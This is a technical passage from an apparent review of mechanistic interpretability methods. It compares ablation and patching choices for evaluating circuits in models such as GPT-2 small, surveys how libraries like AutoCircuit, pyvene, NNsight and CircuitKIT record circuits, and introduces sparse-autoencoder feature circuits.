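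Conmy and colleagues ran into the same problem while searching for circuits. In one run on the IOI task, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the subgraph shrank. They came to prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole probability distribution is from the model's and is zero only when the two are identical. Their search never found the heads that lower the correct name's logit when it used logit difference, and it found them with KL divergence only at settings that kept many other heads too.

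The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before computing a percentage, or a percentage is computed for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The circuit's average is 90% of the model's average, but the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average can also hide how much the scores vary between prompts. The middle half of the prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points.

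A high score means more if a random circuit of the same size would not reach it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all 100.

### Token positions and generated text

Patching between two prompts requires their tokens to line up, and so does averaging over a dataset. If a replacement name takes two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts by one position, and the patch inserts activations from the wrong token. Mueller and colleagues prevent this in their IOI prompts by using only names that are a single token in every model they test.

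"Mean ablation" can mean replacing an activation with an average taken at the same position or with one taken across all positions. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each position in a template, so the activation at a name was replaced with an average of activations at other names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead pools all positions, which mixes names with words like "the" and "to".

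A circuit may also specify positions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) restores activations only at the positions each edge specifies. When Miller and colleagues ignored the positions specified in the IOI circuit, its score fell consistently. In a circuit for completing Python documentation (the docstring task), keeping components only at their listed positions gave low scores, which suggests that computation at other positions also matters. One head in that circuit has two functions at different positions.

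These tests score predictions on a fixed text. When a model generates text, it first runs over the whole prompt and usually stores every head's keys and values. Each later pass processes only the newest token and reads the stored keys and values. If a researcher patches head 5.5 at the second "John" during the first pass, the stored keys and values of later layers at that position stay altered, so the patch can affect every token that follows. Without storage, the model recomputes the whole text at each step, and the patch lasts only while the hook is attached. A hook that selects the last position patches a new token at every step if it stays attached.

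An intervention can also lack a matched value once the clean and corrupted runs produce different words, because the next token in one run then has no counterpart in the other. Feeding both runs the same continuation solves this, but the experiment then no longer tests what the model would have written. Miller and colleagues' six choices don't include the generation step, so researchers who study generated text have to add it.

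### What to put in place of the removed values

Setting a component's output to zero removes everything the component contributes, including what it contributes on every prompt, such as the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if the circuit should explain only which name the model outputs. But zero is an arbitrary value, as Li and Subramani note, and the network may never have produced it.

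Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes what varies. Its results depend on the dataset and how much of it is used. The IOI circuit's score, for example, rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts. The average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a head that outputs +1 and −1 equally often. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this objection and two others from earlier work on causal scrubbing, a stricter test: averages can affect performance unpredictably, and they remove variation the model may depend on. The paper still uses mean ablation, on practical grounds that do not answer these objections. In its early experiments, circuits were much less robust to arbitrary values from the training distribution, and it argues that the loss of rigour is acceptable.

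Resampling replaces a component's value with one it produced on another input. A specification should state whether that input is drawn at random or is a matched corrupted prompt, which shares most of its tokens with the clean one. Matched prompts make the inserted value less likely to clash with the rest of the text, but someone has to design them, and for many behaviours there is no obvious way to do it. Matched prompts also help define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random name, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers the right name to a random one, which differs from accounting for why it outputs the right name.

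A resampled value can also push the model toward a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every component with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they instead used values from a corrupted prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values favored the wrong sport.

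Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. Their method, optimal ablation, is an attempt to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces a component A with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(x, A = a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's ordinary prediction, M(x, A = a) is its prediction with A set to a, and L is a loss that measures the difference between the two. Gradient descent finds the constant. Since it is the same for every input, it can't carry information about any particular one. If another replacement that is also independent of the input does more damage, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

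On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the excess was large for every method except matched prompts. For the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under random resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. It was 89% of the loss with matched prompts, so matched prompts cause relatively little spoofing. For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than matched prompts, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than random resampling.

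Some of this is true by definition, because a constant chosen to minimise the loss will give a lower loss than other constants. The result for the IOI circuit, which researchers had worked out by hand, is more interesting. With other replacements, a search could find smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as support for their measure, because they assume that careful manual work had found most of the important parts.

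They also applied the method to factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They removed the subject of a sentence and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. With optimal constants in place of the subject, the best group restored 42.6%, compared with 20.2% with random noise. The groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 1.7% with optimal constants and 7.0% with noise. Optimal constants therefore showed a larger difference between these groups and the best one, although nobody has independently established where the model stores these facts.

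In the toy circuit, the fitted constants partly make up for the cut edges, so a good score doesn't show that the three remaining edges can reproduce the network's outputs on their own. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with squared error as the loss, the best constants are 5.75 for x and about −55.5 for A, although A only outputs 2, 4 or 6 on these inputs. The circuit then outputs 10.3, 45.3 and 88.3, close to the full network's 12, 42 and 90. Fitting the constants also adds computation to a search such as ACDC, which tests one edge after another, because they depend on the circuit and would have to be fitted again for every candidate.

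### How much the choice changes the results

Conmy and colleagues compared three methods of finding circuits on tasks for which they had a reference circuit: ACDC; Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns which components to keep; and HISP, which ranks components by their gradients. The scores below are areas under a curve (AUC). A method scores 1 if it ranks every edge of the reference circuit above all others, and about 0.5 if its ranking is random. The two Tracr tasks use tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program reverses a list, and the other tracks the proportion of x's in a sequence.

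| Task | Replacement | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reverse | Corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| IOI | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Docstring | Corrupted | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | Zero | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

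When activations were replaced with zeros, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, but on IOI it fell from first place to second. HISP's scores hardly moved, so the other two methods account for the changes in ranking. The metric also matters, since ACDC's AUC on the task involving years fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when it minimised a task-specific score instead of the KL divergence.

Miller and colleagues traced the result on the proportion task to the reference circuit. One of its edges, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge if the intervention replaces the edge's values with zeros, which removes the positions, but not if it replaces them with values from another input, which preserves the positions. Conmy and colleagues had used values from another input to search for a circuit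 that was correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit and applied all three methods to edges, each method recovered the Tracr circuits perfectly.

This may not explain all of the original scores, because Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the position information in their corrupted inputs, which should have made the edge matter. Either way, a set of prompts does not determine a single correct circuit until someone has also chosen the replacement.

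Miller and colleagues varied one ablation choice at a time in trained models. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when nodes are replaced with average values. Replacing edges instead raised the score substantially, and when the circuit's token positions were also respected, the median was well over 100%. Values from corrupted prompts gave lower scores than averages, but the difference was clear only for nodes and was not significant for edges. Scores also depended on which name came first in the prompt. For the docstring circuit, edge ablation gave much better results with averages than with corrupted values.

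*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues for the claim that the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Miller and colleagues report changes in the scores of given circuits and a mismatch between search and reference, but they don't report a reversed ranking. The evidence for a reversal is in the table above.

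Newer results confirm the sensitivity but suggest that it varies. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) took circuits found with corrupted values and retested them with averages. Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate generally kept most of the graph, which fits the idea that the replacement matters more when it covers more edges. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the choice of replacement made little difference to the method for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise, whereas ranking heads by ablating them singly scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Some conclusions therefore hold when the replacement changes, and repeating the analysis with another replacement shows whether a given one does.

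### Can an intervention create a state the model never reaches?

If an intervention puts a network in an unusual state, its response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily interventions can produce such states. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The model naturally produces both coordinate values, but not together. Resampling can therefore produce unusual states even though it uses only values from real inputs, which is the usual argument for it. Grant and colleagues also measured such divergence in language models under several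 common kinds of intervention.

They reply that divergence is often harmless, since an activation may move in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Divergence does harm when the unusual state activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate, so that the model can give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well these cases can be told apart. They added artificial pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations did not help. On a task with gendered pronouns, patches that worked through an added pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better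 test forced later neurons back into their natural ranges and checked whether the answer stayed the same, but it was unreliable when the pathway used unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of learned patch on a grammar task, but they had deliberately kept that patch from using the direction known to carry the relevant information. The results are fairly reassuring for ordinary patches. However, Liu and Chen replaced activations at one place in the model, whereas a test of a small circuit can replace values on more than 30,000 edges at once. Their results provide little evidence about that case.

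### A checklist for a complete specification

The right-hand column describes the test in which the IOI circuit scored 87%.

| Field | What to state | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and any weight processing | GPT-2 small |
| Graph | Nodes, edges and parts exempt from ablation | Heads at token positions; MLP blocks exempt |
| Circuit | Parts kept, with their addresses in the code | 26 heads at listed positions |
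| Prompts | Clean and corrupted sets, and how they correspond | 15 templates; corrupted prompts use three unrelated names |
| Target | Nodes, edges or paths; circuit or complement | Nodes in the complement |
| Direction | Which input the model runs on, and which values go in | Clean run, values from corrupted prompts |
| Replacement | Type of value, and the data behind it | Mean over about seven prompts per template |
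| Positions | Where the change applies, and how prompts align | All positions outside the circuit; one mean per position |
| Downstream | What the model recomputes and what stays fixed | Everything recomputed |
| Generation | Passes affected, and whether keys and values are stored | Not applicable; one pass |
| Metric | Quantity, and where it is read | Logit difference at the last token |
| Score | Baseline, order of averaging and spread | Circuit's average ÷ model's average; no baseline |

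## How do existing tools write circuits and interventions down?

Several libraries can run the interventions described so far, but none of those compared here stores every checklist field in one file. Some store a list of edges but not the replacement values, which the researcher has to supply. Others store an intervention but have no object for an edge between two components.

One intervention on GPT-2 small illustrates the differences between the tools. Head 9.9 is a name mover head in the IOI circuit. The intervention replaces this head's direct contribution to the model's output with its contribution on a corrupted prompt, and changes nothing else in the clean run. If o is the head's output on the clean prompt and o* is its output on the corrupted one, the intervention adds o* − o to the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token.

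This edge is unusually easy to patch because only the output reads the stream after the last layer. An edge such as the one from head 5.5 to the keys of head 8.6 is harder to patch, because many other components also read the stream at that point and the patch must not alter what they read.

### Edges as basic objects

AutoCircuit gives each edge a name. One example on the front page of *AutoCircuit* is "A2.4->Resid End", the edge from head 4 in layer 2 to the output, so the edge from head 9.9 is "A9.9->Resid End". The experiment looks like this:

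```python
model = patchable_model(gpt2, factorized=True,
                        slice_output="last_seq", separate_qkv=True)

with patch_mode(model, ablations, ["A9.9->Resid End"]):
    logits = model(clean_tokens)
```

The first call in AutoCircuit builds the graph, and its settings determine which edges exist, so a list of edge names is incomplete without them. According to AutoCircuit's *Graph utils*, `factorized=True` connects every component to all later ones. Without it, edges run only between adjacent layers, so "A9.9->Resid End" does not exist. `separate_qkv` determines whether each attention head has three inputs or one, and `seq_len` gives each edge a copy at every token position.

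The replacement values are in `ablations`, a tensor that the researcher computes beforehand. It holds a value for each of the 157 sources in GPT-2 small, but this experiment uses only the one for head 9.9. If the tensor contains zeros instead of values from the corrupted prompt, the same code performs a zero ablation. AutoCircuit defines seven types of replacement, five of which are means. The means differ in whether they average over the current batch or the whole dataset, over clean prompts, corrupted prompts or both, and over each token position separately or all positions together. The tensor has no label showing which type it contains.

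Names are also easy to get wrong. `patch_mode` goes through the model's edges and switches on those whose names are in the list. According to a comment in the source code, an error for unknown names still has to be added, so the misspelled "A9.9->Resid_End" would patch nothing and return the clean logits. Even the library's front page seems to include an edge that GPT-2 doesn't have, "MLP 2->A2.4.Q". The heads of a layer run before its MLP block, so MLP 2 can't feed head 2.4, and by the library's rules for building the graph, the call would skip this edge.

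An edge object can include a token position, but its name contains only the source and the destination. If the graph has separate edges for each position, the string "A9.9->Resid End" matches all of them, and a researcher who wants only one has to pass the edge object. This would matter for an edge into an earlier head, but it doesn't matter in the example, because the logits at the last token depend on the final stream only at that token.

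AutoCircuit saves search results as scores. AutoCircuit's *How it Works* explains that the scores are in a dictionary that maps each reader's module name to a tensor with one number per incoming edge. If the sources are numbered in the order of computation, with the input as 0, head 9.9 is number 1 + 13 × 9 + 9 = 127. A file of scores therefore identifies each edge by its place in a tensor, and someone who doesn't know how the library ordered the sources can't tell which edge a score belongs to.

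Phylliida, in *ACDC*, a separate implementation of the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, also makes the edge a basic object, but puts the patching code inside it. Each edge has a node label at either end, and each end also has the name of a TransformerLens hook point and a function to run there. The example would look like this:

```python
Edge(
    label="9.9->output",
    input_node="head 9.9",
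    input_hook=("blocks.9.attn.hook_result", store),
    output_node="output",
    output_hook=("blocks.11.hook_resid_post", patch_output),
)
```

The function `store` saves the outputs of the heads in layer 9. The other function selects head 9 and adds the difference to the final stream:

```python
def patch_output(x, hook, input_hook_name, batch_start, batch_end):
    out = storage[input_hook_name][batch_start:batch_end, :, 9]
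    x[batch_start:batch_end:2] += out[1::2] - out[0::2]
    return x
```

Clean and corrupted prompts alternate in the batch, so `out[0::2]` contains the clean values and `out[1::2]` the corrupted ones. The replacement value thus depends on the function and the order of the data. Phylliida pairs "John and Susan went to the store. John gave an apple to" with the same text except that Susan gives the apple, so the right answer becomes John. On this corrupted prompt, head 9.9 would presumably promote John, the wrong name for the clean prompt. The patch could therefore do more damage than one with the unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used, even though the edge object would be the same in both experiments.

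A dataset object holds the prompts, the position of each prompt's last token, and the right and wrong answers. A configuration object holds the metric and the threshold below which the search cuts an edge.

This design doesn't depend on attention, and Phylliida's main example is Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads. The edges in that example connect the embedding to each layer, the layers to one another, and each layer to the output. The drawback of this flexibility is that Python functions define what each edge means, and another program can't easily inspect them. Node labels are also free text, so if one edge ends at "head 9.9" and the next starts at "head 9-9", the library treats them as different nodes, and the search removes any edge that is no longer on a path from input to output.

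### Edges built from activation differences

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, made the intervention the basic unit. A configuration names a layer, a component and a type of intervention, and can also specify the unit for counting positions, such as time steps in a recurrent network. It has no field for an edge, so the researcher first calculates o* − o and then adds it to the output of the last layer:

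```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 11,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention})
patchable = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

out = patchable(base=clean, unit_locations={"base": 13},
                source_representations=difference)
```

Head 9.9 appears nowhere in this configuration, so someone reading the saved file could see that it adds a vector after layer 11 but not which head the vector came from. A configuration that replaced the head's output in layer 9 would be easier to understand, but it would patch the node, so the new value would reach 76 inputs instead of one: the 72 inputs of the heads in layers 10 and 11, three MLP blocks and the output.

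The prompts and token positions are arguments of the call, not part of the configuration. The configuration can include a constant replacement value, but the difference used here fits only one pair of prompts. Positions count from zero, so index 3 is the fourth token. Wu and colleagues call it the third in their first example but treat it correctly in a later one.

Storing the intervention separately helps when part of it is learned. Some pyvene interventions use gradient descent to learn a direction in the activations, then replace the value along that direction rather than the values of chosen neurons. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to find a single direction in layer 8 that carries a country's capital, so that swapping its value from a prompt about Italy into one about Spain makes the model answer "Rome". The library can save the modified model and upload it to Hugging Face's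 public hub, so other researchers don't have to repeat the training.

pyvene can also combine interventions. In parallel mode, they apply to the same run. In serial mode, a value from an already modified run goes into the next one, which is also what the path patching of Wang and colleagues requires. For generated text, a researcher can choose the steps at which an intervention applies.

Recurrent networks call the same module once per time step, and an ordinary hook runs on every call. pyvene counts the calls and intervenes only at the chosen step. Hooks can also work on a state-space model when each layer processes the whole text in one call, as Phylliida's hooks do on Mamba. Wu and colleagues' claim that earlier hook-based libraries fail on any recurrent or state-space model is therefore too broad as a statement about hooks.

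NNsight also leaves the edge to the researcher, but it can keep the calculation as part of the experiment. In the current syntax, as documented for nnsight 0.8.4, the example could look like this:

```python
head = slice(576, 640)

with model.trace(corrupted):
    z_corrupted = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, head].save()

with model.trace(clean):
    z = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, head]
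    W = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.weight[head]
    model.transformer.h[11].output[:] += (z_corrupted - z) @ W
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Columns 576 to 639 hold head 9.9's z, and multiplying the difference in z by the matching rows of the output matrix gives o* − o.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library turns such code into an intervention graph. The model has its own graph, whose nodes are PyTorch modules and the values that pass between them. The researcher's operations form a second graph. Links called getters carry values from the model into this second graph, and links called setters carry results back. The library merges the two graphs and runs them together. The merged graph must have no cycles, so an intervention can't read the output of layer 11 and use it to change layer 9 in the same run.

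In these graphs, unlike in the component graph, layer 9's `c_proj` is one node for all 12 heads, so head 9.9 exists only as a range of columns. The head's edge to the output is a chain of operations that select the columns, subtract, multiply and add. A reader could work out which head was involved from this chain, though not from the pyvene configuration. But the second run receives `z_corrupted` as a block of numbers, so a record of that run alone would not show which prompt produced them.

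The library can store an intervention graph as JSON, a common text format for data, and run it locally or on a server. Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, a service that hosts large models for many researchers. Much of the design supports remote use, because the server has to receive the experiment separately from the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted more research on capable models. In their survey, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

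The library's paper describes the 2024 design. The documentation for version 0.8.4 describes interventions as ordinary Python code that the library runs alongside the model. A JSON file from an early version may not load in a later one, so an archived experiment should include the library version and the original code.

### Files that store scores

CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, stores the result of a circuit search in a record called CircuitScores. The record contains a task description, the model name, the search algorithm and its settings, the granularity, and a score for each component. The granularity is either "node", meaning whole heads and MLP blocks, or "neuron". Other parts of the library read this record to evaluate the circuit or modify the model.

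The listed fields don't include edges, so this record can't express the intervention on head 9.9. It can include a high score for the head, but that score doesn't separate the head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. CircuitKIT's graphical display does show edge scores, but a researcher would have to use TransformerLens, on which CircuitKIT is built, to patch the single edge.

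Converting an edge circuit into a list of nodes can lower its score. In a test on the IOI task, Seth and colleagues kept a fixed number of nodes for each search method. The circuit from ACDC, which searches over edges, scored 0.208 when corrupted values replaced everything outside it. Circuits from three gradient-based methods all scored 1.000. The researchers attribute ACDC's low score to converting its edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to the search itself. They didn't score the original edge circuit in the same comparison, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the conversion.

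In CircuitKIT, the "neuron" setting has two meanings. By default, an MLP neuron is one of the numbers that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. With the `post_act` option, it is one of the block's hidden units, which is the usual meaning. In GPT-2 small, each block has 768 neurons by default and 3,072 with `post_act`. Neuron 500 exists under both settings but refers to different quantities.

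CircuitKIT stores the data by reference. The task name "ioi", for instance, points to prompts and a metric that come with the library. For other data, a short task file can specify a spreadsheet, the columns with the prompts and answers, the metric, and a method for creating corrupted prompts. By default, CircuitKIT drops any pair whose clean and corrupted prompts have different numbers of tokens. The remaining pairs depend on the model's tokenizer, so a record that specifies only the spreadsheet doesn't determine the set of prompts.

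The evaluation, not the circuit record, specifies how values outside the circuit are replaced. In one sample run on the IOI task, the same record of a 46-node circuit scored 0.97 when the parts outside the circuit received corrupted values and 0.33 when the library ablated them.

MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, accepts circuits as files. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition that used the benchmark, required one folder per model and task, with a name such as `ioi_gpt2`. Each folder contains either one file with an importance score for every node or edge, or nine files that mark each node or edge as inside or outside a circuit. Both types can be JSON or PyTorch `.pt` files. The nine circuits may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. In GPT-2 small's 32,491-edge graph, the smallest circuit can have at most 32 edges and the largest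 16,245.

This format can include the edge from head 9.9 to the output, but it can't express the example intervention. The files specify what to keep, and the evaluation ablates everything else, so patching one edge alone would mean keeping all 32,490 others, far above the 50% limit.

The benchmark supplies the prompts, replacement values and metric. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports 10,000 training prompts, 10,000 validation prompts, 1,000 public test prompts and 1,000 private test prompts for IOI. Participants must upload a circuit to have it scored on the private prompts, so in this case the data are deliberately kept out of the circuit file.

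A common set of edges lets researchers combine results. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merged the scores that different methods gave to the same edge, for example by taking their average or maximum. If one project had used AutoCircuit scores and another Phylliida edges, the researchers would first have had to work out which edges were the same.

| Tool | Edges | Replacement value | Prompts | Metric | Is an edge a basic object? |
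|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCircuit | Names or edge objects | Separate tensor | Surrounding code | Surrounding code | Yes |
| Phylliida's ACDC | Edge objects | Function in the edge, applied to paired prompts | Dataset object | Configuration object | Yes, but the user codes the difference |
| pyvene | Not stored | Passed with the call; constants can be stored | Passed with the call | Surrounding code | No, built from a difference |
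| NNsight | Not stored as edges | Part of the intervention | Passed with the call | Can be part of the intervention | No, built from a difference |
| CircuitKIT | Not in the listed fields; scores for components | Chosen at evaluation | Task name or task file | Task name or task file | No |
| MIB submission | Score or membership for each edge or node | Set by the benchmark | Set by the benchmark | Set by the benchmark | Yes |

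In Seth and colleagues' comparison, CircuitKIT is the only library that covers discovery, evaluation and application. The comparison lists all six types of evaluation for CircuitKIT and two for MIB, but the six types are the ones CircuitKIT offers. It also lists "No" for AutoCircuit under custom data, although AutoCircuit's search function accepts a user's data loader. The "No" makes sense if custom data means templates that build prompt pairs from a spreadsheet. The comparison is a fair guide to what CircuitKIT adds, but other criteria would favour other tools. AutoCircuit, for example, would do better than CircuitKIT on single-edge interventions.

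### Why changes to weights need a registry

CircuitKIT can also use a circuit to change the model's weights. It can remove unimportant components, store them at lower precision, or restrict further training to the important ones. Seth and colleagues keep these changes separate from interventions on activations. Discovery and evaluation work on any model that TransformerLens can load, because its hook points give activations the same names across architectures. Changing the weights also requires an entry in a registry that maps each architecture's components to their weight matrices.

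Removing head 9.9 shows what such an entry has to contain. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the head's query, key and value weights are columns 576–639, 1,344–1,407 and 2,112–2,175 of `c_attn`, and its output weights are rows 576–639 of `c_proj`. Many other models have separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and store them transposed. With grouped-query attention, deleting one head's key and value weights would damage the other heads that share them. Seth and colleagues use an explicit registry because a program that matched matrix names automatically could easily change the wrong weights.

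The registry has entries for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which the paper's experiments use. It also has entries for Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon that the paper describes as structurally complete.

Weight changes are also less precise than interventions on activations. Setting the output weights of head 9.9 to zero removes its contribution to all 76 inputs that read it, at every token and on every prompt. The edge from head 9.9 to the output has no stored weight of its own, because its virtual weight is a product of matrices that other edges also use. A weight change also can't reproduce the corrupted value in the example, because that value depends on the prompt. In general, deleting a component's weights corresponds to zero ablation of a node, so a good score with corrupted values on edges doesn't guarantee that the model will work after the deletion.

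Exporting a modified model can also change its components' addresses. CircuitKIT first zeroes the weights of the components it prunes, which leaves the numbering intact, but it deletes those components when it exports the model. If head 9.3 is deleted, the old head 9.9 may become head 9.8. A circuit file therefore has to identify the exact version of the model it describes.

### What a shared format would need

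No tool discussed here reads the following file, but it shows what a shared format might contain for the example:

```json
{
  "model": "openai-community/gpt2, original weights",
  "graph": "heads and MLP blocks; separate Q, K and V inputs",
  "indexing": "from 0, without a start token",
  "patch": [{"from": "head 9.9", "to": "output", "token": 13}],
  "run_on": "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to",
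  "values_from": "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to",
  "recompute": ["final normalisation", "unembedding"],
  "metric": "logit of ' Mary' minus logit of ' John' at token 13"
}
```

AutoCircuit would need a small program to translate the edge into its notation and compute the replacement tensor from the second prompt. For pyvene or NNsight, the program would also have to generate code to calculate o* − o. Edges into earlier components would need more code. An importer for CircuitKIT's record would have to reject the file. If it silently converted the edge to the node "head 9.9", the patch would apply to 76 inputs instead of one.

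The lack of a common graph is probably the hardest obstacle. A program can turn a list of edges into a list of nodes, but it can't recover the edges from the nodes. A shared format could require each file to define its graph, so an importer can check whether a conversion would lose information.

Differences in naming are easier to fix, but they still cause trouble. *nnterp* (2025) explains that every architecture in the Hugging Face library has its own naming conventions and internal structure. Interpretability tools add further differences. AutoCircuit counts a transformer block as two layers, one for attention and one for the MLP, so head 9.9 isn't in its layer 9. CircuitKIT was verified against TransformerLens 2.18, and support for version 3, which introduced new hook names, was still planned. AutoCircuit's graph code accepts HookedTransformer, the older TransformerLens model class, but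 raises an error for classes it doesn't recognise, so it would presumably need an update to work with the newer TransformerBridge.

Some information is hard to express as plain data. A fixed token number works for one prompt, but a tool has to find a position such as "the second occurrence of the repeated name" separately in each prompt. Participants in another part of the MIB competition, which involves locating variables inside a model, submit a Python script that selects the token positions. Metrics can be just as complicated. Averages and learned directions are large tensors that belong in separate files, with a note of the data that produced them. A standard could cover the common cases with fixed terms and allow code for the rest, although files with code would be harder to check and to move between tools.

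MIB avoids most of these difficulties by fixing the graph, prompts, replacement and metric in advance. This works well for a competition, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no benchmark that specifies them.

In any format, the file should also include the expected metric for one prompt, before and after the patch. A researcher who loads the file into another tool can then run the prompt and compare the numbers. If the tool skipped a misspelled edge, the patched result would equal the clean one. If it patched the whole node or used a different corrupted prompt, the result would probably also differ from the expected value.

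## What if the nodes are learned features instead of modules?

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. These are easy to locate in the code, but one component can do several unrelated jobs, like the head with two functions in the docstring circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues consider such components too coarse for this reason in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A researcher who finds that an MLP block matters on a prompt still doesn't know which of its jobs it was doing.

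Single neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, a later layer can distinguish the three, even though the first neuron's value changes with all of them. Researchers try to recover such directions, called features, and use them as the nodes of the graph.

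### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature is active when its fᵢ is above zero. The direction eᵢ determines what activates the feature, and vᵢ is what the feature contributes to the sum. The constants cᵢ and b come from training, and ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training keeps ε small and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active to work out what it represents.

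Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method for building circuits from these features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as each vector has dimensions. Each feature and each error ε became a node at each token position. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. With them included, the rewritten network computes exactly what the original does. Changing feature i from fᵢ to fᵢ* means adding (fᵢ* − fᵢ)vᵢ to the activation and leaving ε unchanged.

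Patching so many features one at a time would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated their effects from gradients:

effect ≈ (patched value − clean value) × gradient of the metric

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. The estimate can be far off where the model is strongly nonlinear. In the toy network, B squares its input, which is 3 on the clean input. The gradient there is 6, so the estimated effect of lowering the input to 0 is −18, but the true effect is −9. Averaging the gradient as the input goes from 3 to 0 gives 3, which leads to the correct effect of −9. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points in this way because the simple estimate was too small for the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

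One test of the method was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". A circuit of features needed fewer than 100 nodes to explain most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons (here including any coordinate of an output vector) needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because an error node counts as one node but carries a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

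The circuit examined by hand for sentences of this kind had 86 nodes. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the verb. The circuit is easy to follow, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so it doesn't account for most of the model's performance.

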